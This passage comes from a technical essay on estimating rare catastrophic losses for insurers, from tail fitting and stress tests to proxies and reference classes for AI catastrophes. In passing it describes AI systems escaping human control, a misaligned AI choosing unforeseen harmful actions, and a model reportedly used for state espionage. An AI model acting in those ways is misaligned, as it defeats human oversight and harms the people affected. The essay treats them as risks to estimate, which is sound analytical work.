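With a tail index of 1.2 and a limit of $2bn, the average payment is $1.65bn, while the average loss is $6bn. If the true index is 0.85, the average loss is infinite, but the average payment rises only to $1.73bn. The insurer could therefore badly underestimate the largest losses and still earn about the profit it expected. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and limits protect cyber and nuclear insurers, so their profits are evidence, at most, that they priced the capped part adequately.

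Even for that part, a profitable history can be luck. An insurer that prices a loss as a 1-in-200-year event when the true rate is 1 in 40 years will probably go two decades without a claim, with an excellent loss ratio throughout.

The distinction between recognised and unrecognised risks also depends on judgements made after the losses. Cyber insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected systems, and counts it as a failure to foresee a pandemic. Sceptics say insurers failed to price cyberattacks, the risk these policies covered. Trout's explanation may be right, especially as the ratios later fell. But if analysts can reclassify bad years as unrecognised risks afterwards, the record for recognised risks will always look good.

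Whether insurers had recognised the risk of terrorism before 11 September also depends on how the risk is defined. They knew about terrorism and had already paid for attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had not foreseen an attack on the scale of 11 September. Clauset and Woodard later found that it was not a statistical outlier among terrorist attacks. Someone who defines the risk as "terrorism" would say that insurers recognised it and failed to price it. A fair test of Trout's conclusion would need a list of recognised risks that insurers wrote down before the losses.

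Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, so he has an interest in showing that insurers can price new catastrophes. He discloses this, says the company did not fund the paper, and includes cases in which insurers failed. The evidence on business interruption and terrorism supports the second half of his conclusion, that insurers can suffer very large losses from causes they have not considered, but the first half rests mainly on capped policies and on premiums from after the accident.

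### Few cases, mostly chosen by disaster

For the Shuttle and nuclear power, it is possible to compare the estimates with counts of events:

| Estimate | Estimated rate | Recorded rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 | About 1,500 times too low |
| All older solid rockets | 1 in 25 booster flights | 1 in 270 | About 11 times too high |
| Mature solid rockets | 1 in 50 booster flights | 1 in 270 | About 5 times too high |
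| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 517, up to early 1981 | About 39 times too low |
| Insurance premiums of 1981 | 1 in 400 reactor-years | None in roughly 4,000 since | At least 3 times too high |

The estimates based on older failures or on premiums were too high, and those based on engineering judgement or analysis of the system's parts were too low, by larger factors. But each recorded rate comes from two events at most, so most of these factors could be several times larger or smaller. The only secure conclusion is that the estimate by NASA's managers was too low, because even the lowest rate compatible with two losses at 95% confidence, about 1 in 560, is 180 times theirs.

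These cases are also a biased sample. Feynman examined NASA's estimates because a Shuttle had exploded, and Three Mile Island drew attention to the Reactor Safety Study. Agencies that overestimate a risk seldom face an inquiry, so the well-known cases tend to be ones where the official estimate was too low, even if such estimates are usually sound.

Of these estimates, only the booster figures came from a proxy in the strict sense, an older record used in place of a missing one. They have been tested against only one failure of one technology. That is enough to show that a proxy can be more accurate than confident judgement, but far too little to show how inaccurate proxy estimates typically are.

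The cases are more consistent in what the estimates left out. *Columbia* was lost because of foam from a tank that nobody had studied the way they had studied the boosters. The Fukushima reactors melted down after a flood, and the American near-miss data had left out floods. Lockdowns caused losses under policies that insurers thought excluded pandemics. One of the two Shuttle losses came from outside the boosters, which were all the proxy covered. That would justify doubling a booster-only estimate, but a factor based on two losses is little better than a guess.

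## Stress-testing an estimate that cannot be checked

An insurer or regulator may have to act on an estimate decades before enough losses have occurred to test it. Until then, analysts can only test the reasoning behind it and the decisions that depend on it.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

An estimate of one in a million is the chance of a catastrophe if the argument behind the estimate is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the chance of a catastrophe if it is not:

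P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose an analyst estimates a risk of one in a million, gives the reasoning a 1% chance of being wrong, and thinks the risk would be one in a thousand in that case. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possible mistake, so refining the original calculation would hardly help.

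A 1% chance of failure is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues distinguish failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory of the Earth's heat omitted radioactivity, then unknown, and he estimated the planet's age at 20 to 40 million years. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. As for calculation, hospital studies find dose errors in about 1–2% of drug administrations. Such errors can enter a proxy estimate at many steps.

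The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is harder to estimate. In the running example, losses above $100bn have an estimated return period of 840 years. If the argument has a 5% chance of failing, and the yearly risk in that case is 1 in 100, the return period falls to about 610 years. If that risk is instead 1 in 10, the return period falls to about 160 years.

A conclusion can hold even when the argument for it is flawed. Physicists had put the risk that an American particle collider would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion a year, partly because cosmic rays cause similar collisions and the Earth is still here. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, since nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their corrected bound was even lower, at one in a trillion.

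If an estimate of one in a billion is mistaken, the true risk can be much higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues give this answer to the objection that a mistake might just as well mean a lower risk, which they accept for ordinary probabilities. The formula therefore matters much more for the $100bn loss than for the proxy's 0.30 losses a year.

If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, both fail one time in 10,000, and the 11 in a million falls to about 1.1 in a million. The physicists Giddings and Mangano took this approach for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, arguing that they would evaporate and that, if they did not, they could be shown to be harmless from the long lives of dense stars. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^(−40). Even several good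 arguments cannot support a number that small, because the chance that they share a mistake is far larger. Two proxies adjusted by the same analyst are also likely to share mistakes.

### Finding the assumption that moves the answer

A sensitivity test changes one assumption at a time. In the running example, the yearly rate of losses above $100bn is

c · λ · 100^(−α),

where λ is the proxy's rate, α is its tail index and c is the new risk's rate divided by the proxy's. With c = 1, the result is once in 840 years. The table varies each input over a 95% range.

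| Assumption | Range | Return period of a $100bn loss |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy's rate, allowing only for chance | 0.16 to 0.52 a year | 480 to 1,600 years |
| Proxy's rate, allowing also for change over time | 0.07 to 1.3 a year | 190 to 3,600 years |
| c, if such risks typically differ threefold | 0.12 to 8.6 | 98 to 7,200 years |
| Tail index | 0.62 to 1.97 | 58 to 29,000 years |

Which input matters most depends on the size of loss the user cares about. The tail index matters most here, so an analyst with a limited budget should look for more evidence on severity. For losses above $1bn, the tail index drops out of the formula and c matters most.

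This test needs a plausible range for each input, and the range for c is a judgement. It also misses the effect of several inputs being wrong at once. If c is 8.6 and the tail index is 0.62, a $100bn loss occurs about once every seven years. That combination is improbable if the two errors are independent, but less so if one cause, such as growing dependence on a shared supplier, raises both the number of losses and the share that are huge. Analysts can vary all the inputs together by drawing them at random, but they must then specify how the inputs are related. Neither method tests the assumptions built into the formula, such as a single power law.

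### Bounds and worst-case curves

An analyst who doubts the curve can calculate a bound that holds for many curves. Every loss above $100bn is also a loss above $1bn, so if losses above $1bn occur at most 0.52 times a year, losses above $100bn cannot occur more often than that. This is the simplest such bound, but it is far too loose for setting a premium.

In *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, Lam and Mottet (2015) assume only that the tail is convex, then search for the convex tail that makes the outcome of interest worst. A tail is convex if the density of losses falls more and more slowly as losses grow, which is true of all the usual tail curves.

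Assuming a convex tail bounds the frequency of losses tightly near the data but very loosely far from it. If the analyst knows the running example's rate of losses above $1bn, and the height and slope of the density at that point, then losses above $1.2bn occur at most 0.244 times a year, against 0.241 on the fitted curve. For losses above $100bn, the bound is still 0.22 a year, or about once in five years, because a convex tail can drop steeply just above $1bn and spread the remaining 73% of losses over arbitrarily large sizes.

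A tighter bound requires staying closer to the fitted curve. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, look for

sup { P(X > x) : D(P, P_ref) ≤ δ },

the highest chance of a loss above x under any distribution P within a distance δ of the fitted distribution P_ref. The usual measure of distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. It is a poor choice for heavy tails. However small δ is, the permitted distributions include some with tails so heavy that the expected loss is infinite.

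Blanchet and Murthy therefore use Rényi divergence,

D_q(P, P_ref) = ln( E_ref[(p/p_ref)^q] ) / (q − 1),

where p and p_ref are the densities, E_ref is an average under the fitted distribution, and q is greater than 1. A higher q penalises large departures more heavily. They prove that the worst-case tail index is the fitted one multiplied by (q − 1)/q, whatever the value of δ. If q is 2, the running example's index falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Keeping it above 1, so that the expected loss stays finite, requires a q above 6. The analyst's choice of distance measure therefore settles how heavy the worst tail can be.

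In one test, Blanchet and Murthy used 48 years of rainfall data from south-west England. The fitted curve put the 100-year daily rainfall at 98.6 mm. With q = 2 and a δ of 0.05, which they estimated from the data, the worst case was 132.2 mm. A different standard method gives 106.3 mm, but the top of its 95% interval is 147 mm, so the "worst case" does not cover the ordinary statistical error under that method.

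The same q and δ have a larger effect on the running example's severity curve. A $100bn loss becomes a 1-in-180-year event instead of a 1-in-840-year event, and a $1tn loss becomes a 1-in-870-year event instead of a 1-in-13,000-year event.

Blanchet and Murthy also simulated 2,000 losses from a power law, adding 50 to every loss above 5, much as a second mechanism might. Most of the standard 95% intervals for the 1-in-1,000 loss fell far below the true value, while the worst-case bound stayed above it. But the sample contained hundreds of the enlarged losses, and a δ estimated from the data will not allow for a mechanism that has not yet produced any losses. The method also does not test whether the proxy is relevant, because it starts from the curve fitted to the proxy data.

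### Working backwards from ruin

In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts with a failure and works out which assumptions would make it likely. Suppose that events in the running example occur at the proxy's rate and an insurer covers the whole loss from each one. The insurer holds $30bn, enough for the 1-in-200-year loss, and a larger loss would bankrupt it. The analyst then looks for changes in the assumptions that would make bankruptcy a 1-in-50-year event.

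Quadrupling the rate of losses would be enough. If exposure doubles every year and the danger per unit stays constant, the rate will quadruple in two years. A tail index of 0.79 instead of 1.2 would have the same effect, and given the 12 proxy losses, there is about an 11% chance that the index is that low. Doubling the rate and lowering the index to 1.0 would also have this effect. Two $16bn losses in one year would bankrupt the insurer too, but the single-event calculation does not count them.

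The insurer can now watch exposure and set a limit on its growth, which is easier than deciding whether the true return period is 200 years or 300. The test requires a clear definition of failure and people willing to look for awkward ways it could happen. It does not show how likely each way is, and it can miss ones that nobody thinks of.

Ord and colleagues similarly work backwards for the Large Hadron Collider. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth must then be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They say that nobody has given a substantive argument for a figure that low, though they do not claim that the true figure is higher.

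### Scenarios for losses that have never happened

The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. One scenario in its 2024 data call described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta, and gave the date, time and wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their property, business-interruption and workers' compensation losses, but not how likely the attack was. They can estimate the losses by checking which of their customers are inside the contaminated area.

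*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this exercise to advanced AI and adding the missing probabilities. It sorts catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An agency would write a detailed scenario, moving one event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Underwriters who did not write the scenario would then estimate its yearly frequency and its cost. The agency would add the result to the total, publish it and start again.

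The total, which they call the process-knowable risk estimate, is in its simplest form

λ_O · ξ_O + Σ λ_I · ξ_I,

where λ is a frequency, ξ is an average loss, O stands for observed events and I for imagined ones. Suppose observed events cost $100m a year on average. Underwriters put one scenario at $50bn every 500 years and another at $200bn every 1,000 years, which adds $100m and $200m. The estimate is then $400m a year, four times what observed history alone gives.

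Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who does no organised speculation but still notices a share π of the imagined risk. That analyst's bias is (π − 1) · λ_I · ξ_I. In the example, an analyst who notices none of the risk has a bias of −$300m. The advantage of speculation shrinks as the analyst notices more of the risk without it.

But this formula measures bias against the speculative estimate rather than the true risk, so the speculative estimate will always appear less biased. If the underwriters' frequencies are ten times too high, the imagined events actually cost $30m a year and the true total is $130m. The estimate from history alone is then $30m too low, while the speculative estimate is $270m too high. In general, adding imagined events brings the total closer to the truth only if their estimated cost is less than twice their true cost, and estimates of unprecedented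 events can easily be off by more than a factor of two.

Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the size of losses, but assume that these average out to zero. They also consider underwriters who panic and writers who exaggerate. Because the underwriters are separate from the writers, a sceptical underwriter can give a lurid story a low frequency. This improves the estimate only if underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the imagined calamity grows, as the model assumes. That assumption is doubtful, because underwriters have the least experience of the largest calamities.

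Specifying an exact address and wind direction makes the Atlanta losses easier to calculate, but the chance of that exact attack is practically zero. The underwriters therefore have to estimate the frequency of a whole class of similar attacks, and they may count that class twice if they use two scenarios from it.

No empirical test supports the claimed gain yet, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest trying the process to find out. They also note that scenario writers may stay close to familiar events, attackers may learn from published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system might choose an action that nobody has imagined. A better-supported benefit is that a scenario can show where someone could interrupt the chain of events, which can be useful even if the estimated frequency is wrong.

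### When commercial models disagree

Cyber insurers can buy catastrophe models from several vendors, and the differences between them give a practical measure of model uncertainty. In 2023 the broker Guy Carpenter ran data from 1.8 million policies through models from CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and Moody's RMS. Advisen's *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B* (2023) gives the ranges for the global cyber insurance industry:

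| Return period | Lowest model | Highest model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | $5.5bn | $24.4bn | 4.4 |
| 200 years | $15.6bn | $33.4bn | 2.1 |

For a fixed loss of $20bn, the models' frequencies differ at least fourfold, even though the models seem to agree better about the rarer loss. One model has a loss of that size happening more often than once in 50 years, and another has it happening less often than once in 200 years.

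Guy Carpenter (2023) thought that the results of cyber models were gradually converging as more data became available. An article on the following year's update had a more cautious headline, *Cyber models view of risk not necessarily converging* (Singh, 2024). All three vendors had revised their models, but the update, *Refocusing the Lens* (Guy Carpenter, 2024), found that the earlier conclusions generally still held. According to ICMIF's summary of the update, also titled *Refocusing the lens*, the revenue of insured companies was the main source of divergence, especially in the tail. Industry and country mattered less in the tail because an extreme event hits many kinds of company at once.

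Wilkins says the differences may arise partly because vendors define the same cover differently or make different assumptions about which companies use which cloud provider. Missing data can matter as much as the choice of model. Coalition, a cyber insurer, reports that in tests by Gallagher Re, altering inputs such as a customer's name or industry changed the output of some models by between −55% and +35%.

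Gallagher Re combines three models by choosing one at random for each simulated year, which averages their exceedance probabilities with equal weights. The blended curve doesn't show how much the models' results differ, so a user also needs the separate results.

Disagreement between models is also likely to understate the uncertainty, because vendors calibrate their models on many of the same past events and can omit the same future ones. Three models that agree on $30bn may share a mistake, just as two similar safety arguments can.

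### Whether to state a number at all

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. In an August 2026 article, the reinsurer Gen Re applies this distinction to AI and cyber insurance. The chance of drawing an amber marble from an urn of 20 is 1 in 20 if exactly one is amber, but it is unknown if nobody knows how many are amber. Gen Re classes the largest AI and cyber events as uncertainty. A model will still produce a figure for them, but only by assuming a distribution that nobody has estimated.

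Gen Re's alternative is to limit the loss in the contract. It imagines an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2m limit, and $150m in yearly premiums. Ordinary incidents cost a predictable $50m a year. But 4,000 customers use the same AI coding assistant, and if someone corrupts the model behind it, all of them could claim at once and the insurer could owe $8bn. If the policies pay at most $100,000 each for an event with a shared source, it owes at most $400m, or 267% of yearly premiums. This calculation uses only counts, limits and premiums.

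The cap limits the insurer's loss from each event but does not reduce the damage. If each of the 4,000 customers lost $2m, they would bear $7.6bn of the total themselves. The cap also does not limit how many events occur in a year.

By contrast, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that analysts often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Setting a price implies a probability. If Gen Re's imaginary insurer charges its customers a total of $10m extra a year for the capped cover, it breaks even at a yearly probability of 10/400, or 2.5%. If it offered the full $8bn of cover for the same $10m, the break-even probability would be 1 in 800. An insurer that accepts that price is betting that the event is rarer than that, whether or not it states a probability.

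A defender of Knight's distinction can reply that declining a bet doesn't imply a precise probability. Someone who thinks the chance could be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 may reasonably refuse to buy or sell cover at a price that implies 2.5%. This reply holds when refusing is possible and has little downside. But an insurer that already holds the policies must decide how much capital to keep, and European law requires enough to cover a 1-in-200-year loss. If the insurer refuses to state a probability, it must still choose an amount, and that choice will rest on an unstated assumption about the probability.

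Gen Re is right that a premium based on an invented distribution deserves little trust. But an insurer that chooses a cap of $100,000 over one of $10,000 or $1m is still judging whether the extra premium is worth the extra risk. For that, it only has to decide whether the probability of a severe loss is above or below the break-even point, without knowing it exactly. It can publish a range to show how confident it is in that decision.

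### Choosing without agreeing on a model

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for conditions of deep uncertainty, in which analysts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the list of possible events. The method looks for a choice that does tolerably well under many models instead of the best choice under one. Analysts test each option under every model, then look for the conditions in which a promising option fails and try to improve it.

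One way to compare options is by regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best one under the same model. Suppose Gen Re's insurer can charge an extra $40m a year for full cover against the shared event, $10m for capped cover, or nothing if it excludes the event. Three models give yearly probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 20 for the event. The table shows each option's expected yearly profit in millions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

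| Option | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover | 32 (0) | −40 (46) | −360 (360) | 360 |
| Capped cover | 9.6 (22.4) | 6 (0) | −10 (10) | 22.4 |
| Exclusion | 0 (32) | 0 (6) | 0 (0) | 32 |

Capped cover has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best option under only one of the three models. The insurer can choose it on that basis without settling which model is right. Full cover looks best if the event is very rare, but a single $8bn event would cost the insurer about 42 years of total premiums, at $190m a year including the extra charge.

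The method still depends on which models are on the list. If the insurer adds one with a yearly probability of 1 in 5, capped cover loses $70m a year under that model. The maximum regret for capped cover rises to $70m, and exclusion becomes the better choice by this criterion. Someone still has to decide whether 1 in 5 is plausible enough to include, even though the insurer does not have to give the new model a weight.

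## Estimating AI catastrophes from older domains

The term "AI catastrophe" covers losses of very different sizes and causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* divides these losses at $50bn. It forecasts that private insurers will offer limited cover below that threshold for events such as the failure of a widely used AI supplier, which it compares to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. It forecasts almost no private cover for losses above the threshold, which include those from biological attacks planned with AI and systems that escape human control. For comparison, it cites the 11 September attacks, which cost the United States about $150bn in 2026 dollars, and COVID-19, which cost about $20tn. Some experts also warn of human extinction, which has no precedent.

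The size of a past event can be uncertain. The paper puts the American cost of the CrowdStrike outage at tens of billions of dollars, while the cyber study by Henderson and colleagues used a figure of $1.7bn.

An analyst needs to separate AI catastrophes by cause, find a proxy for each cause, and add up the resulting frequencies. A curve fitted to losses from one cause can't estimate the frequency of all of these losses, even if it is extended to large enough amounts. For example, extending Henderson and colleagues' cyber curve to $20tn gives one such loss about every 3,800 years. That would be the frequency of computer failures that cost two thirds of a year's American output, and it would not include pandemics, because software failures don't cause infections.

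### Five possible proxies

Cyber losses are the closest match for a market-wide outage or an AI-assisted attack on computers, and can inform estimates of both severity and accumulation. Cyber insurers have modelled failures of large cloud providers for years, and AI agents run on the same clouds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of the cloud services that agents use, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. An analyst can use such figures to estimate how many firms one failure would affect, but not how often failures will happen.

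Past attack frequencies are a weaker guide, because they depended on the number of skilled attackers. In 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers reportedly used Anthropic's Claude for espionage campaigns in which it carried out 80–90% of the tactical work without human help. AI also helps defenders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to fix 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. That is about 20 times the 2025 monthly rate. Nobody can tell from losses before 2026 whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such a jump.

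Nuclear power is a useful comparison for rare accidents in a technology with elaborate safeguards. However, its accident rates are per reactor-year, and AI has no agreed equivalent. At the worldwide rate of one core melt per 1,900 reactor-years, treating each of ten leading AI models as a reactor implies one severe accident every 190 years, while treating each of 10,000 large companies that use AI as a reactor implies about five a year.

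The most important difference from nuclear power is that all customers of an AI model use the same model, so a flaw reaches them all at once, whereas two reactors of the same design have separate equipment and staff. Developers also replace AI models too soon for any model to build up a record as long as a reactor's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use at about 50 years for nuclear plants and 8 months for AI agents.

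As with laboratory accidents, past pandemics can inform the severity of a biological attack planned with AI, but not its frequency. Even the severity may differ, because an attacker could choose a deadlier strain than nature usually produces, or release it in many places at once. The yearly frequency of attacks is roughly

number of people able to do it × yearly chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds.

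Suppose that 1,000 people are able to carry out an attack, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. On average, there would be one successful attack every 1,000 years. If AI raised the number of able people to 50,000 and nothing else changed, there would be one every 20 years. The natural record doesn't show how many people are able to attack, how likely they are to try, or how often they succeed.

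Terrorism records are evidence for the second number, since they show how often people attempt mass murder. But the frequency of attacks is unstable, and rose twentyfold between 1999 and 2006. The main difference from AI is that terrorists take years to recruit and train, and the police can arrest them, whereas anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of an AI system.

Terrorism records can also help estimate the severity of a loss that frightens people. By the figures in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, deaths and destroyed property account for $56bn of the $150bn total loss from 11 September. Most of the rest came from changes in behaviour. The total was 2.7 times the direct loss, a multiplier of 2.7. The paper warns that an AI disaster with about $100bn of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. If "several" means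 three, the multiplier is 30, more than ten times that of 11 September. The paper's reason is that the economy now depends heavily on AI investment, which by some estimates supplied over one percentage point of American growth in 2025. This dependence may justify a higher multiplier, but the terrorism record does not show how much higher.

Industrial accidents are most useful for estimating how quickly a new technology becomes safer. In American industry, injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, or about 4% a year. Deaths under anaesthesia fell tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, or about 11% a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that AI use grew by about 350% a year from 2023 to 2025. If use kept growing that fast and each use became 11% safer every year, accidents would still quadruple annually.

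AI may be improving faster than that. The paper's index of recorded incidents only doubled each year while use grew 4.5-fold, so incidents per use fell by more than half each year. According to the paper, the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The paper also reports that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, which the rate per use does not measure.

Industrial accidents are a poor guide to the severity of AI losses because most are local, while an AI system can cause damage in many places at the same time. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, but they lived near one factory.

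### Reference classes for human extinction

None of these five records contains human extinction, so estimates of that risk have to use looser comparisons. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) collects reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. He knew of no earlier attempt to do so. The table gives his estimates for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
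|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable species appears | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
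| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

Freitas-Groff uses these classes to derive prior probabilities of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction from AGI by 2070. He also looks at the share of the world's resources controlled by intelligent species, governments and corporations. This gives priors of 5% to 60% for the share of human resources that AGI would come to control, a higher range than the one for extinction.

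His combined estimate depends heavily on the type of average. The weighted arithmetic mean across the classes is about 3.8%, while the geometric mean is 0.03%, less than a hundredth as large. The classes are more like rival theories of what AGI resembles than noisy measurements, which favours the arithmetic mean. But much of that mean comes from the class of more capable species, which he also gave the most weight.

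The estimates within that class vary just as much. About half of large animal species died out in the millennia after humans arrived, so if the class contains only humans, the extinction rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also divided this figure by the eight living species of great ape, since he knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused, and got 6.25%. Dividing by about 450 primate species gave 0.11%. All three estimates use the same fossil evidence and differ only in which species they count as intelligent.

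Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise that needs many subjective judgements, and asks readers not to treat it as the final word. He considers the class of existing AI systems uninformative about extinction because AI has killed too few people for a curve to be fitted reliably. One sign of this is that his yearly chance of an AI killing 8 billion people came out higher than the chance from all AI companies since 1982 combined. Another, which he does not mention, is that the table gives this class a geometric mean of 0.14%, which is above the top of its range. No average can be higher than the top of its range, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

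### Counting inventions that did not end the world

Earlier inventions are perhaps the most natural class for AGI. Freitas-Groff listed those that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. None did. To get a probability from a record without events, he started with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, the same starting point that the FAA used for rocket failures. It behaves like half an extinction and half a harmless invention. After n inventions without an extinction, the distribution is Beta(0.5, n + 0.5), and its mean is

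0.5 / (n + 1).

The only number in this formula that comes from history is n. Freitas-Groff counted the inventions in three ways, and his results imply the following values of n for a 50-year period:

| Way of counting | Implied n | Chance of extinction from the next invention | Highest rate with at least a 1% chance of no extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting back from the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening | 6.9 | 6.3% | 49% |
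| Distinct categories of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Individual inventions | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |

The last column gives the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.01, a calculation similar to the rule of three, which uses 95% confidence. Analysts can lower the estimate by splitting categories into individual inventions or raise it by merging them. The half extinction in the numerator comes from the prior. A prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely would change the formula to 1/(n + 2) and raise the estimate for nine categories from 5% to 9%.

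Freitas-Groff thinks these figures are too high because they ignore humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years, and suggests treating them as an upper bound. But nearly all of those years passed before anyone had an invention that could threaten the whole species. Our survival through them is good evidence that natural extinction risks are low, but much weaker evidence about new technologies. The count of inventions also has the same selection problem as the Earth's survival in the debate over particle colliders, since any surviving observer would count zero extinctions.

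Critics call such exercises "reference class tennis". One side proposes a class with a high rate, the other answers with a low one, and they choose between them using the same intuitions that the method was meant to replace. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of their rates still suggests a reasonable range. He adds that the exercise shows which comparison people must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, people who take humanity's effect on other animals as their model should worry more about AI.

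The last part of this reply is persuasive. Two people whose estimates are 0.1% and 50% can find that they disagree about whether chimpanzees belong in the class, which is a more manageable question. The claim about a reasonable range is weaker, because the range depends on which classes someone thought to include. Freitas-Groff concludes that concern about AGI does not require speculation and that most of his classes do not support a better-than-even chance of extinction. Those conclusions are modest enough that they would survive most changes to his list, but his average of a few per cent would not.

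### Loss anchors for AI agents

Insurers of AI agents mostly deal with smaller losses, such as a deleted database, for which older records are closer to the new risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* collected 31 public loss events to check whether its assumed severities were realistic. It calls them anchors and sorts them by the kind of task that an agent might perform:

| Task | Events | Largest loss | Source of the largest loss |
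|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | $5,000 | Fine over invented legal citations |
| Customer support | 10 | $292m | Theft of payment-card data from the retailer Target |
| Coding | 10 | $500m | Delta Air Lines' own estimate after the CrowdStrike outage |
| Databases | 8 | $2.3bn | Attack on Change Healthcare, by the company's projection |
| Finance | 2 | $460m | Trading-software error at Knight Capital |

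The smallest anchor is the $812 that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a customer about fares. Of the 14 events the paper describes individually, only this one and the invented citations were caused by modern AI. The other 12 each cost at least $10m, about 2,000 times as much as the citations, so the anchors for large losses depend entirely on the relevance assumption. The largest anchor is also almost three million times the smallest, so hardly any assumed severity could conflict with the anchors.

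The paper also checked its categories of loss against 10,037 incidents in a public cyber incident database. All but one fitted at least one category, which shows that the categories are broad enough. The paper takes no frequencies from either collection. The database could not supply them because its incidents were caused by attackers and employees, whose opportunities and mistakes differ from those of AI agents, and because it omits the occasions when nothing went wrong.

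The paper takes the loss frequency for its simulated insurance portfolio from a different proxy, the published failure rates of AI agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The simulation assumes that every failed task causes a loss, but most failures probably cost little in practice, since a user can discard a bad answer or run a program again. To turn a benchmark failure rate into a claim frequency, an insurer would need to know what share of failures leads to a claim, which neither benchmarks nor cyber records show.

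*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* presents its results as comparisons between pricing methods, not as insurance rates. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sampled loss labels unchanged, but the paper says this does not confirm the dollar amounts. Its method is limited to agents with defined tasks and permissions. Agents that set their own goals have no comparable histories, so the paper recommends that insurers wait for narrower uses or explicit caps before covering them.

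*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes more use of older claims, proposing to combine AI incidents with decades of claims for copyright infringement, defective products and professional negligence to obtain usable baselines. Insurers can learn from these claims what courts award for a given harm. But the claim frequencies reflect how often human professionals and conventional products fail, so an insurer would have to adjust them for AI agents. The paper also suggests that insurers test each customer's system and use the scores as a substitute for claims data, but they would still need to know how test failures translate into losses.

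### Where the assumptions strain most

AI capabilities change within the life of a single insurance policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold during a one-year policy and 512-fold over three years. Useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the data describe systems much less capable than the ones being insured. The relationship between task length and losses is unknown, and better agents may make fewer mistakes, so the analyst cannot simply scale up old losses in proportion to task length.

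The discount formula for proxies can show how quickly a record of AI losses becomes less informative. Suppose that each four-month doubling changes the loss rate by a typical factor of 1.3, in an unknown direction. The variance of the logarithm of the rate then grows by (ln 1.3)², or 0.069, every four months, reaching 0.21 after one year and 0.62 after three. A proxy record can count as no more direct losses than one divided by this variance, so a one-year-old record of AI losses counts as at most 4.8 current losses, and a three-year-old record as at most 1.6. The factor of 1.3 is an assumption, but a larger factor would make old records lose value faster.

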